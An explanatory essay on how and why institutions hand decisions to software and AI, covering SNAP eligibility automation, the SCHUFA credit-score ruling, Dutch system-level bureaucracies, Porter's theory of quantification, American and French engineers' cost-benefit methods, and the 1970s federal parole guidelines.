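# Which institutions hand decisions to AI first, and why

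## What does it mean to hand a decision to an AI system?

Governments, companies and professions make millions of decisions a year about individual people: who gets a benefit, a loan or a visa, and who pays a fine. Officials and experts once made most of these by judgment. Many organizations have since moved them to fixed rules and numerical scores, then to software, and lately to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions of its own. Some agencies handed over their routine cases decades ago, while others still have staff decide nearly everything. The historian Theodore Porter argued that organizations replaced expert judgment with numbers mainly where outsiders distrusted the experts. Other explanations are cost, accuracy, or the weakness of the people the decisions affect. Testing any of these explanations against AI requires knowing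 when a decision has passed from a person to a system, which the official rules don't reliably show.

Delegation here means letting a system's output settle a case. Delegation is formal when the rules allow the system to decide, and effective when a person still signs off but almost always follows the system.

### One claim for food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees it and the states run it. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service explains in a toolkit for states that federal law requires them to have public employees hired under a merit system interview applicants and determine whether they qualify and for how much.

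Suppose a warehouse worker with two children applies. Her last two pay slips include overtime that she doesn't expect to get again.

In the oldest arrangement, a caseworker decides alone. She interviews the applicant, reads the pay slips and judges whether the overtime counts as regular income, though a colleague might judge differently.

When software summarizes the file, the caseworker reads a page giving the household's size and average monthly income. If the software has included overtime in the average without flagging it, she may never learn that there was a judgment to make about how to count it. She still makes the decision, and she can check the pay slips if she thinks to.

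In the next case, the software flags claims that look wrong. For example, it finds a mismatch between the applicant's stated income and her pay slips, and the caseworker asks for more documents. Michigan has a broadly similar tool that checks cases before approval. The software directs the caseworker's attention to the flagged claims. She still decides the others if she reviews them, but if they go straight to payment, the software has decided them. Canada does this openly with some tourist visas, where a tool approves applicants it rates as low-risk and an officer reviews only the rest, according to Raso and Adelmant in *Bureaucracy*.

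In another arrangement, the software recommends an outcome, such as "deny, income over the limit", and the caseworker signs the decision. She has full authority to disagree, but whether she does depends on habit, workload and how much she trusts the software.

Last, the software decides and sends the letter, and a person looks at the case only if the applicant appeals. This is formal delegation, and for SNAP eligibility the merit-staff rule stands in its way, though the rule already leaves limited room for automation. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lets a Georgia bot prepare renewals but not certify them, while bots in Illinois and New Mexico process periodic reports from start to finish when a household reports no change. In Texas, a bot that finds a perfect match in death records updates the case, and a notice of adverse action then goes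 out if the household has only one person. The rule is also under review. The agency's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose trials in which people outside the merit system certify claims, though a human would still make the decision.

### Where the decision moves

When software recommends a decision and a caseworker signs it, the decision can pass to the software without any change in the rules. The simplest evidence of this is the override share, the fraction of recommendations that caseworkers reject. An office that rejects 300 in 1,000 is still making the decisions, while one that rejects 5 in 1,000 has delegated them, even if its manual assigns them to caseworkers.

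A low override share may mean that the software reaches the conclusions caseworkers would have reached anyway, or that they have stopped checking its recommendations. To distinguish these explanations, an agency can have caseworkers decide a sample of files without seeing the recommendation. Let *b* be the share of these blind decisions that differ from the software's, and *o* the ordinary override share. If overrides come from the same disagreements, then 1 − *o*/*b* is the fraction of disagreements that disappear when caseworkers see the recommendation.

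Take two offices that each override 1% of recommendations. In one, blind caseworkers disagree with the software 12% of the time, so about 92% of disagreements disappear. In the other they disagree 1.2% of the time, and only about 17% disappear. Both offices have effectively delegated, since the output settles 99 cases in 100. But only in the second does the signature still work as much of a check. (The caseworkers in the first office may be right to give way, if the software is better than they are. Planting a few recommendations known to be wrong, and counting how many get through, would help settle that.)

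European law already has a version of the override test. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the personal data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its clients made the decisions. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a score counts as a decision under that rule when it plays a determining role in granting credit. The court relied on a factual finding that too low a score led the lender to refuse "in almost all cases".

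That finding covers only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone who has a low score while still thinking hard about people with high ones, so override shares should be calculated separately for approvals and refusals. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that, under the ruling, the same score can be a decision at one bank and only information at another. This is awkward for a scoring company, which must know its legal duties in advance. But the ruling seems right as a description of delegation, which depends on how the institution uses the output.

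Under California regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* page dates to January 2026, technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses its output without human involvement. According to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. These conditions concern the reviewer's position and conduct, whereas the European court looked at results. A business could train its reviewers and give them the file and the authority, and they might still approve everything.

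### From officials to system designers

The standard account of how officials lose control of decisions predates modern AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines large Dutch agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. It starts from political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has real freedom in how to handle them.

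Decisions about Dutch student grants passed from officials to computers in stages. Officials used to know their applicants, and they estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could also be arbitrary. A woman might get a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step of a process means standardizing the steps before it, so each addition left officials less room for judgment. By the early 1980s, officials were formally responsible for every grant, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail, and the computer decided alone unless a student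 objected.

In this case, effective delegation came first and the law followed. For Dutch traffic fines, the law changed first. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could weigh the circumstances. A new law that year moved these offenses from criminal to administrative law, and a new information system accompanied the change. Cameras recorded the violation and computers issued a fixed fine.

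Bovens and Zouridis distinguished three forms of bureaucracy, and the arrangements for the SNAP claim fit them fairly well.

| Form | Human part in a single case | Who shapes outcomes | SNAP arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Full | Case managers | Caseworker decides alone |
| Screen-level | Partial | Production managers, with officials working through the software | Software summarizes, flags or recommends |
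| System-level | None, unless the citizen objects | System designers | Software decides, people see appeals |

In the system-level form, judgment moves to the people who turn the law into code. They must choose definitions, settle vague terms and decide which databases to connect. An administrative court later rejected how the designers of the student grant system had translated the rules on travel expenses. A designer who misreads a rule gets every case under it wrong, not just the cases a single official would have handled.

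Bovens and Zouridis also listed conditions that favor the change, including laws with an if/then structure, large numbers of similar cases, centralized organization, and an alliance of lawyers and system designers backed by managers who want efficiency. They saw many benefits in the result, since software decides only from the data it is given. They cited research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level form, which keeps a human in place, may be the worst of the three.

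Their evidence came from two favorable cases, and they made no claim about teaching, nursing or policing. Later evidence from the kind of work they studied supports them. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of some 11 million yearly tax returns. It also reviews studies in which officials kept more freedom than the theory predicts. Staff can adjust what they type into a system to get the outcome they want, and nobody records that as an override. The override share can therefore make an office seem to follow its software more closely than it does.

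### Discretion, legitimacy, scrutiny and oversight

Discretion is an official's or expert's freedom to decide a case by their own judgment. *Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013) surveys the views of lawyers and other scholars and finds that the concept has many sides. Two matter most for measurement. Researchers can measure the discretion that rules grant by counting how many criteria call for judgment ("reasonable", "good cause") rather than set a number or a date. They can measure the discretion that people use by how much officials' decisions differ when they get the same file, or files assigned at random.

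A body has legitimacy when others accept its standing to decide by judgment alone. That acceptance may rest on election, professional status or long-standing trust, and a body without it has weak legitimacy. Researchers can measure legitimacy through surveys of public trust or by how readily courts defer to the body. American courts long deferred to federal agencies' readings of the laws they administer, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how administrative law supports the legitimacy of unelected agencies by requiring them to act for limited purposes, give reasons, hear the public and submit to review. Any test of Porter's explanation should measure legitimacy before an agency adopts the software. Otherwise, researchers might infer weak legitimacy from the agency's adoption of strict rules and then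 count the case as evidence for the theory.

Outside scrutiny is pressure on an institution to justify its decisions, whether from courts, legislatures, auditors, rivals or the press. It can be measured by counting lawsuits, audits, hearings and critical news stories, and by the amount of money at stake. SNAP agencies now face a lot of it. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the national payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. Most states with rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs, starting in October 2027 according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches*. Civil-liberties groups are also applying pressure. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the group is asking for evidence that the state's tool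 works and had federal approval.

Institutions can face more scrutiny for some kinds of mistakes than for others. A finance expert told Blake that the main SNAP error rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away, who are covered by a separate measure. A state could therefore lower the error rate that costs it money while more families go without help.

Oversight is everything that can detect and correct a wrong decision, including human review, audit, disclosure, appeal and the courts. To measure it, an auditor could draw a random sample of decisions, have qualified people decide them again, and check how many of the wrong ones existing oversight had corrected within, say, a year. Counting appeals is much easier but much less informative. Few Dutch drivers appeal their fines, which could mean that the fines are correct or that appealing isn't worth the trouble.

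Even a person who does complain may not get a decision changed. In Britain's Universal Credit, a welfare payment, software calculates the monthly amount from wage data that employers send to the tax office, and welfare staff can't correct errors in those data. Raso and Adelmant argue that a related difficulty arises in court, because a claimant must name a responsible body, but data providers, officials and contractors may each have done part of the work of deciding.

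### Why a count of AI uses misleads

Governments often publish lists of their AI systems, but the number of entries can be a misleading measure of how much decision-making they have handed over. The automation guidance from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service lists 13 entries from eight states. Kentucky has four, for tools that answer general questions, report the status of a case, scan documents, and process reports of no change. The first three make no decisions. Texas has only one entry, a bot that acts on death records and can trigger the loss of a benefit.

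Volume distorts the picture even more. The Dutch income tax system settles nearly ten million returns a year, but it would be only one line in an inventory. It might not appear at all, since it runs on conventional calculation that few people would call AI. A useful measure is the share of an institution's yearly decisions that a system's output settles, by rule or in practice. Hardly any institution publishes that figure, so estimates have to come from override shares, case volumes and court findings like the one about SCHUFA.

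### Speed of delegation and thinness of oversight

We need to forecast two quantities. The speed of delegation is how much the share of decisions that AI systems settle rises each year. The thinness of oversight is the share of wrong decisions that nobody detects and corrects.

Delegating decisions to an AI system sometimes weakens oversight, because taking the caseworker out removes one check. But an agency can delegate quickly and keep strong oversight if it publishes its rules, audits random samples and makes appeals easy. Oversight can also gradually weaken in an agency that has formally delegated nothing, because everyone counts the caseworker's signature as the safeguard and nobody measures what the caseworker's review catches.

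Porter argues that institutions hand over decisions because outsiders are pressing them. If so, delegation should be fastest where auditors, courts and reporters are watching, and they can also find mistakes. A rival explanation is that institutions delegate first where the people affected are too weak to object, which would make delegation fastest where wrong decisions are least likely to be discovered.

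## When did experts give way to numbers in the past?

Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) disputes the familiar story that calculation succeeded in physics and other fields then copied it. His evidence comes from people who worked long before AI, with mortality tables, company accounts and estimates of river traffic. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) pointed out that formal statistical testing caught on before physicists took it up, in fields whose claims outsiders doubted or fought over, including educational psychology, drug testing and even parapsychology. Jerome Ravetz, in *In Numbers We Trust*, his review of the 1995 book for Issues in Science and Technology, noted that high-energy physicists rely heavily on their personal knowledge of which colleagues do reliable work.

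### From distrust to calculation

Porter's argument has four steps:

1. Outsiders, such as legislators, courts, rivals or the public, doubt a group's judgment.
2. The group doesn't have enough standing of its own to ignore them.
3. Explicit calculation makes the group's decisions look impersonal.
4. So the group gives up some of its discretion in order to keep its authority.

The group adopts what Porter calls mechanical objectivity, which means following explicit rules so that the result doesn't depend on who applies them. This guarantees agreement but not accuracy, since two clerks who use the same faulty table will get the same wrong answer.

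Porter's best illustration is income tax. Without a tax code, expert officials would have to decide what each citizen pays. Porter concedes that these "accountant-kings" might do better than rules. But their assessments would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect the officials of abusing their power. So governments write detailed rules, accountants look for loopholes, and governments write more rules. The rules survive even if good judgment would produce fairer taxes, because taxpayers can't tell good judgment from favoritism.

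Pressure alone probably isn't enough to produce strict rules, because a group with enough standing can resist it. An elite, which Porter defines as the people "entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest", can hear the complaints and carry on as before. Officials without an election or some other accepted mandate have more need of a formula. It gives them what Porter calls "power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Economists can work close to important decisions as long as everyone assumes that they are only calculating, but they lose that protection if someone shows that they have been creative.

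Testing this argument takes groups that faced similar pressure with different standing. Porter's book offers two such comparisons.

### Actuaries and accountants

In Victorian Britain, some insurance companies collected premiums but failed before they could pay their customers' claims. Parliamentary committees asked actuaries, who calculate premiums and reserves, how the government could tell a sound company from a bad one. According to a book quoted on the blog Surfing Complexity, experienced actuaries from reputable companies answered that no fixed procedure would work, because a company's soundness depended on "judgment and discretion". They warned that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". If every company had to use the same mortality table and the table was too optimistic, they would all run short of money at the same time.

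Charles Ansell, who testified to another committee a decade earlier, worried about who would apply such rules. He expected the post of government actuary to go to a gifted mathematician fresh from university who knew nothing about running an insurance business. According to Ravetz, the profession also argued that too much openness could alarm the public needlessly, and it proposed informal, private understandings with the government instead. The actuaries largely got their way. They had an obvious interest in their answer, but their point about uniform errors is still a good one.

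American accountants made much the same case in the 1920s and 1930s, and they lost. Porter reports that leaders of the profession called accounting an art of interpretation. They argued that the figures alone were never enough for investors and often misled them, so the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Government regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants set up their own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, from dictating everything to them. Some accountants still objected. In 1941 Walter Wilcox called cost "a very elusive concept" and complained that cost figures gave a false impression of accuracy.

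As a result, American shareholders receive audited figures without the auditor's opinion of whether the company is in good shape. Porter thinks such an opinion could often be very helpful. He also gives reasons for its absence that have little to do with the profession's standing. An auditor who predicted bankruptcy would upset the client, and investors could sue an auditor whose favorable opinion turned out to be wrong.

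The accountants and actuaries had much in common. Both worked with numbers, so greater skill at arithmetic doesn't explain why the accountants accepted standard rules. Both vouched for the finances of companies whose customers or investors couldn't check for themselves, and both told the government that fixed rules would mislead people. In a review essay on the book, Rob Hagendijk asks why the accountants failed where the actuaries succeeded. Porter's answer is that the accountants had modest prestige, worked in a sensitive area and were vulnerable to outside pressure.

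But the cases also differ in country, century and opponent. A parliamentary committee takes evidence and writes a report, whereas the SEC is a permanent agency with legal powers over the companies it regulates. A strong regulator might have beaten the British actuaries too.

Porter's evidence for the accountants' weakness is also partly circular, since he writes that their "deference to routines displays their lack of elite status". His claim that courts and regulators wouldn't trust accountants to interpret the figures is stronger evidence.

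### Better mathematics, looser rules

Comparing French and American engineers is more informative, partly because the French had better mathematics and looser rules. The engineers of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, the state corps for bridges and roads, spent more than a century working out how to value public works. *The origin of cost–benefit analysis* (Jiang and Marggraf, 2021) traces their methods. In 1830 Henri Navier proposed that the state gains from a canal only if yearly traffic in tons exceeds *C*/*S*, where *C* is the canal's yearly cost and *S* is the saving per ton when goods travel by canal instead of by road. A canal that costs 100,000 francs a year and saves 2 francs a ton would need to carry more than 50,000 tons a year.

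Jules Dupuit found a mistake in this kind of reasoning in 1844. Some merchants ship goods only because the canal has made shipping cheap. A merchant who would have paid at most half a franc a ton more than the canal price gains only half a franc a ton, but Navier's rule puts the gain at 2 francs. Economists call the gain Dupuit measured consumer surplus. It became the theoretical basis of cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's benefits and costs in money to decide whether it is worthwhile.

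The French administration never made any of these methods binding. Until the end of the nineteenth century, its planners compared costs with revenue rather than with benefits to the public. Jiang and Marggraf point to the corps' legally recognized monopoly, which meant no rival agency could challenge its figures. Its engineers debated in their own journal and kept producing new methods instead of settling on one. French decision-makers also weighed considerations that nobody could price, such as security and the centralization of government.

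The engineers' social position helped. *The engineer as judge* describes how they came to present themselves as impartial judges of the public interest toward the end of the eighteenth century. *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power* credits the École Polytechnique, founded in 1794, with giving them a collective identity. Calculation added to the authority they already had. Readers of Porter disagree about how secure that authority was. Hagendijk says the French engineers resisted pressure to turn their judgment into rules, and succeeded, while Surfing Complexity groups them with the American engineers, whom politicians wouldn't let decide alone. The French engineers may have lost some arguments over railways without ever accepting a binding formula.

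The US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans and builds federal water projects, began in 1802 on the model of the French corps. Early American estimates of costs and benefits were rough. An 1826 report on the proposed Chesapeake and Ohio Canal put the cost at $22,375,427.69 and the benefits at $81,625,585. The benefits included increases in the value of both land and products, which probably counted some gains twice.

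### The fight over American rivers

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers could get away with rough methods for a long time. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone. Members of the congressional committees that oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts, so they seldom looked closely.

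Congress wrote a cost-benefit test into the *Flood Control Act of 1936*. Under the test, the federal government should take part in flood-control work if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed the estimated costs. Congress didn't explain how to measure a benefit. In the same act, it approved channel work on the Homochitto River in Mississippi, at an estimated cost of $50,000, while noting that there was no report to Congress and that the data were in the office of the Chief of Engineers.

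The same law made conflict between agencies likely. It put the War Department, which included the Corps, in charge of flood-control work on rivers, and the Department of Agriculture in charge of work on the surrounding watersheds. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Department of the Interior, kept its irrigation projects, so all three could have plans for the same valley.

Porter says the legal test didn't change practice abruptly. The growth in spending mattered as much, because bigger projects attracted stronger opponents. Electricity companies, which saw public dams as unfair competition, argued that the Corps exaggerated the value of its power by ignoring how demand changes over the day. Railroads attacked the estimates for waterways that would take their freight. From about 1940, both sent representatives to congressional hearings that had once been friendly to the Corps, and made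 it explain its sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates. They stopped few projects, but the Corps could no longer defend a figure by saying its engineers thought it was right.

Some of the Corps' methods deserved criticism. It estimated the savings from a waterway by comparing the freight rates railroads and barges charged, rather than what it cost them to carry the goods. Resources' *waterway criteria* explains that this distorts the result, because railroads and barge lines add different margins to their costs. The Corps began a general overhaul of its procedures in 1960, about twenty years after the attacks started. Outside pressure seems to have led the Corps to justify its numbers sooner than it led the Corps to correct them.

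The Corps' worst fight was with another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive said the choice should depend on whether the dam would do more for flood control, the Corps' specialty, or for irrigation, the Bureau's. But the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. Local interests joined in, and the open political fight lasted more than a decade.

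The agencies then tried to agree on common rules. In 1946 their joint committee appointed a subcommittee, which spent its first years describing what each agency did. It found "important fundamental differences" in what the agencies treated as benefits and costs, how they measured them, and how thoroughly they counted costs compared with benefits. Its final report, the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), became known as the Green Book.

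The Green Book proposed uniform rules for choices that each agency had made in its own way. One rule was to maximize benefits minus costs rather than the ratio of benefits to costs. Suppose a small dam costs $1 million and returns $3 million, while a bigger one costs $5 million and returns $8 million. The small dam has the better ratio, but planners should choose the bigger one because its net benefit is larger ($3 million against $2 million). The subcommittee expected uniform standards to improve project selection and to help the public and government understand them. Its members, at least, believed that accuracy was part of the reason for the rules.

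The Green Book didn't bring uniformity. It stated its principles in general terms, and the parent committee adopted it only as a basis for agencies to consider. The Bureau rejected its limits on secondary benefits, the gains that spread beyond a project's direct users. The Green Book's staff list includes two people from the Bureau's project planning branch, so the Bureau probably knew what it was rejecting, although Jiang and Marggraf suggest that it may have had no part in preparing the report. The Bureau had good reason to object, because secondary benefits made irrigation look much better. *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Lohmann 1997), a critical history of the technique, describes how the Bureau could credit a dam with the bread that bakers might make from the wheat it watered, and with extra visits to local cinemas.

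In 1952 the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed public works for the president, issued stricter standards. They relied mainly on direct benefits and required every purpose of a project to bring in more than it added to the cost, so planners could no longer use profitable electricity to hide a losing irrigation scheme. Negotiation had failed to produce common methods, so the agencies looked to economic theory for a justification that rivals would have to accept, and recruited academic economists to help. Porter (2007) emphasizes in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* that engineers had been practicing cost-benefit analysis before economists took it up.

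### What the engineers' comparison can establish

State engineers in both France and the United States judged expensive public works and knew how to compare costs with benefits, but the French had a monopoly while the Americans had powerful rivals. The Americans standardized their method first, although it was cruder, which suggests that better technique did not lead to binding rules. The Green Book still measured the benefits of navigation by savings in transport costs, an approach Dupuit had criticized a century earlier. Jiang and Marggraf found no considerable evidence that American experts knew the French work.

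The French also developed their methods mainly for transport, while the Americans developed theirs mainly for water projects. French engineers had a more mathematical education and served a more centralized state. Comparing the Corps before and after the attacks on its figures avoids some of these differences, because the agency is the same. For decades the Corps used loose methods and few people objected. The push for common rules came after railroads, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged its figures. A law requiring a cost-benefit test had not been enough to produce such rules.

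This fits Porter's point about outside pressure better than his point about weak standing. The Corps had prestige and friends in Congress, and it won most of its battles with private companies. The Bureau had the president's support. Two strong agencies with overlapping jobs may need a common measure to settle who builds a dam, even if the public trusts both. Porter describes the whole system as one of unclear lines of power and "overwhelming distrust". That description covers this case, but it broadens his explanation, since an agency can then face pressure to follow rules either because it is weak or because an equally strong rival wants its work.

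### Judgment inside the numbers

The rules left plenty of room for judgment. In 1945 Congress pressed the Corps to justify a dam in Maryland that it had earlier rejected. Lohmann reports that within a few days the Corps raised the ratio of benefits to costs from 0.37 to 1.5, by adding figures for water supply, reduced pollution and extra electricity downstream. The Corps also justified some projects whose ratios were below 1. In the 1940s it reported that projects in Michigan, Alaska and Pennsylvania were justified by the welfare of communities or future development, although their ratios ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. Supporters of one reservoir counted the seagulls that would live on it, the grasshoppers the gulls would eat, and the grain the grasshoppers would otherwise have eaten.

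In 1949 the Corps and Congress rejected a proposal for a "Board of Impartial Analysis" made up of people from several agencies. One explanation, based on Porter's argument, is that the board would have replaced one group's judgment with another's. But the Corps and its allies may also have preferred a formula they could influence to a board that might refuse them.

Porter accepts that calculation hides many judgments, and he treats rule-following as a matter of degree. The Corps case suggests that calculation made decisions easier to challenge, even when officials manipulated the results. To get the Maryland dam approved, the Corps had to name the dam's extra benefits and put a value on each. A railroad with its own experts could then dispute them item by item, which it couldn't do with an engineer's general opinion that a dam was worth building. Ordinary citizens gained less, because they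 rarely had the expertise to follow the calculations.

### Reluctant experts and people without connections

In conversations that began in 2017, Porter told Adam Florin of the magazine Triple Canopy that experts disliked the "straitjacket of inflexible rules" but often felt they had no choice. Left alone, they would have adjusted their methods to the case and made exceptions. Their reluctance matters for his explanation because professionals who believed the rules improved their decisions would have had less reason to resist them. But it doesn't prove that the rules made decisions worse, since people also resist rules that expose their mistakes or take away their power.

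Porter doesn't think discretion is always kinder, either. He asked Florin to consider a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of who needs them. They may respond to the suffering of people close to them and overlook everyone else. People seen as different do especially badly, he said, even when the officials mean no harm. A rule that nobody can bend at least denies special treatment to people with connections. A fixed formula for Dutch student grants, for example, would have ignored whether an applicant could sew. Porter would still let professional discretion temper the rules.

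## Does weak legitimacy explain other cases too?

In the 1970s the US Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners could leave prison early, adopted a table of numbers that its staff could depart from if they gave reasons. Porter didn't build his argument on parole, so the Board is a fairer test of it than the actuaries or the engineers. The University of Michigan, by contrast, dropped a points system for choosing students and returned to reading their files.

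### Eighty decisions a day

Until 1972 the Board worked by judgment and mostly in private. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described its methods that June in *Procedures of the United States Board of Parole* (1972). Eight members and eight examiners handled about 17,000 proceedings a year to grant or deny parole. An examiner read the prisoner's file, interviewed him for 10 to 15 minutes with no lawyer present, and dictated a recommendation after the prisoner had left. Two Board members then typically just noted their conclusion in the file. The Board had to reach about 80 decisions every working day. It had published a list of 27 factors that guided its decisions, but didn't say how much weight each carried, and prisoners never learned the reasons for a decision.

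The Board controlled about two-thirds of the time that people served under fixed-term federal sentences. ACUS wanted the Board to set general standards, show prisoners most of their files, and explain every refusal, but it didn't ask for a formula. It suggested that the Board write full decisions in typical cases, to serve as precedents, and add at least a sentence or two about the individual prisoner to any checklist.

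Maurice Sigler, the Board's chairman, was just as critical of parole boards. In a preface to a June 1973 report by the Parole Decision-Making project, he wrote that boards told the public they considered a prisoner's offense, education, military record, drinking and much else, but didn't know how much weight they gave to any of it. He thought that decision-makers without an explicit policy "tend to function as rugged individualists".

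### How the grid set a release date

The project, a collaboration between outside researchers and the Board, found the weights by studying the Board's decisions. The gravity of the offense, the prisoner's chances of staying out of trouble, and his conduct in prison mattered most. The researchers told the Board that it could rank offenses itself and then decide on a policy. The Board doubted that it was ready, and asked for guidelines based on its decisions over the previous two years. So the researchers calculated the median time served for each type of offense, sorted the offenses into six levels of severity, and set a range of months around the median for each combination of severity and risk. The table therefore recorded the Board's habits, including any undue harshness toward, for example, forgers.

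The Board measured risk with a "salient factor score". Hoffman and Beck (1974), in *Parole Decision-Making*, explain how researchers picked nine items out of 66 by checking which ones went with success after release. They left out some items that predicted well but raised ethical problems, such as arrests that hadn't led to a conviction. A prisoner got two points for having no earlier convictions, or one point for one or two, and the same for earlier spells in custody. Seven other items were worth a point each:

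- being at least 18 when first committed to an institution
- a current offense that didn't involve car theft
- no revoked parole or new offense while on parole
- no history of heroin or opiate dependence
- a high school education or its equivalent
- at least six months of work or full-time study in the last two years
- a plan to live with a spouse or children

The highest possible score was 11. Hoffman (1975), in *Federal Parole Guidelines*, gives the table for adults, in months served before release:

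| Severity of offense (example) | Score 9–11 | Score 6–8 | Score 4–5 | Score 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (minor theft) | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Low moderate (forgery under $1,000) | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–25 |
| Moderate (forgery of $1,000–$19,999) | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| High (organized vehicle theft) | 16–20 | 20–26 | 26–32 | 32–38 |
| Very high (armed robbery) | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |
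| Greatest (kidnapping) | No range | No range | No range | No range |

One of Hoffman's examples is a prisoner with a score of six who had committed a $10,000 forgery. Hoffman doesn't list the items behind the score, but this record would produce it. The man has two earlier convictions (one point) and has been locked up once before (one point). He was 20 at the time, and he has never stolen a car, broken parole or used heroin (four points). He left school early and has had no steady work, and he has no family to go home to (no points).

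Forgery of that size was a moderate offense, so the range was 16 to 20 months. The prisoner had already served 12 months. The Board scheduled a review hearing six months later, at the 18-month mark, and about 81% of such reviews in early 1975 ended in parole. An extra point, say for a high school diploma, wouldn't have changed his range, but losing a point, say for a history of heroin dependence, would have raised it to 20 to 24 months.

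### Room to depart

Examiners could go outside the range if they explained why in writing and another examiner agreed. They could also replace the score with their own written assessment of the risk. Common reasons for an earlier release date included serious medical problems and exceptional progress in prison programs. Hoffman's other example is a car thief with a score of four, whose range was 26 to 32 months. The Board held him longer because he had belonged to a large criminal conspiracy and had recently committed two serious breaches of prison rules. His thefts had already counted against him twice, because they raised the severity of his offense and took a point off his risk score.

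For the gravest crimes the Board published no ranges at all, because it saw few such cases and they varied too much.

The Board began piloting guidelines at five northeastern prisons in October 1972. In the first four months, 63% of recommendations fell within them. By the first half of 1975, with guidelines in use nationwide, the share was 83.8% of 5,993 decisions. The later figure counts decisions forced by the legal limits of the sentence as within the guidelines, so the real change was probably smaller. By the override test, the table had narrowed the examiners' discretion without taking over their decisions. Examiners went outside the range in about one case in six and chose the month within it in the rest. They also rated the severity of the offense, and a different rating could change the range without anyone recording a departure. The project's researchers wanted the Board to watch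 for compliance that was too high as well as too low, since near-total compliance might mean that examiners had stopped thinking about the individual case.

### Why the Board accepted a table

The project report says that the Board had been "under rather heavy criticism for several years" and was working on its own plan for reform. This fits Porter's argument, but the Board was not simply giving in to ACUS's June 1972 complaint when it acted that October. It had asked for the research grant in 1969, according to the United States Parole Commission's *History of the Federal Parole System* (2003). ACUS knew about the study and advised the Board to wait for the results before setting standards.

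The Board members' preferences are better evidence for Porter. The researchers found that members didn't think a table predicting success on parole was much help by itself, but they showed considerable interest in the guidelines, which promised consistency. If they had mainly wanted more accurate predictions, the table should have interested them more. Leslie Wilkins, who co-directed the project, explained the guidelines' appeal. A board that could show how it balanced the risk of reconviction, the seriousness of the crime and conduct in prison could "respond with precision to criticisms". He thought critics would be unlikely to accuse it of racial bias if it also ignored race.

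According to the same report, the Board also had an internal reason for the guidelines. It planned to hand routine decisions to a larger staff of examiners around the country, and guidelines would help it control them. Saving money is a less likely motive, since the Board's budget rose from about $1.4 million in fiscal 1973 to $2 million in fiscal 1974, partly to pay for the reorganization.

### A rule that was easier to defend and easier to attack

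*Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974) began with three prisoners who petitioned the Board in May 1972 to hold a public rulemaking. They did not ask for a score. The Board ignored them until they sued, and during the case it published its table without inviting comment. The federal appeals court in Washington held that both the old list of factors and the new table affected prisoners so much that the Board should have given notice and let the public respond. The court described working out the score as "a purely mechanical operation" and said that the table, because it was closer to a formula, affected a prisoner's chances even more than the list did.

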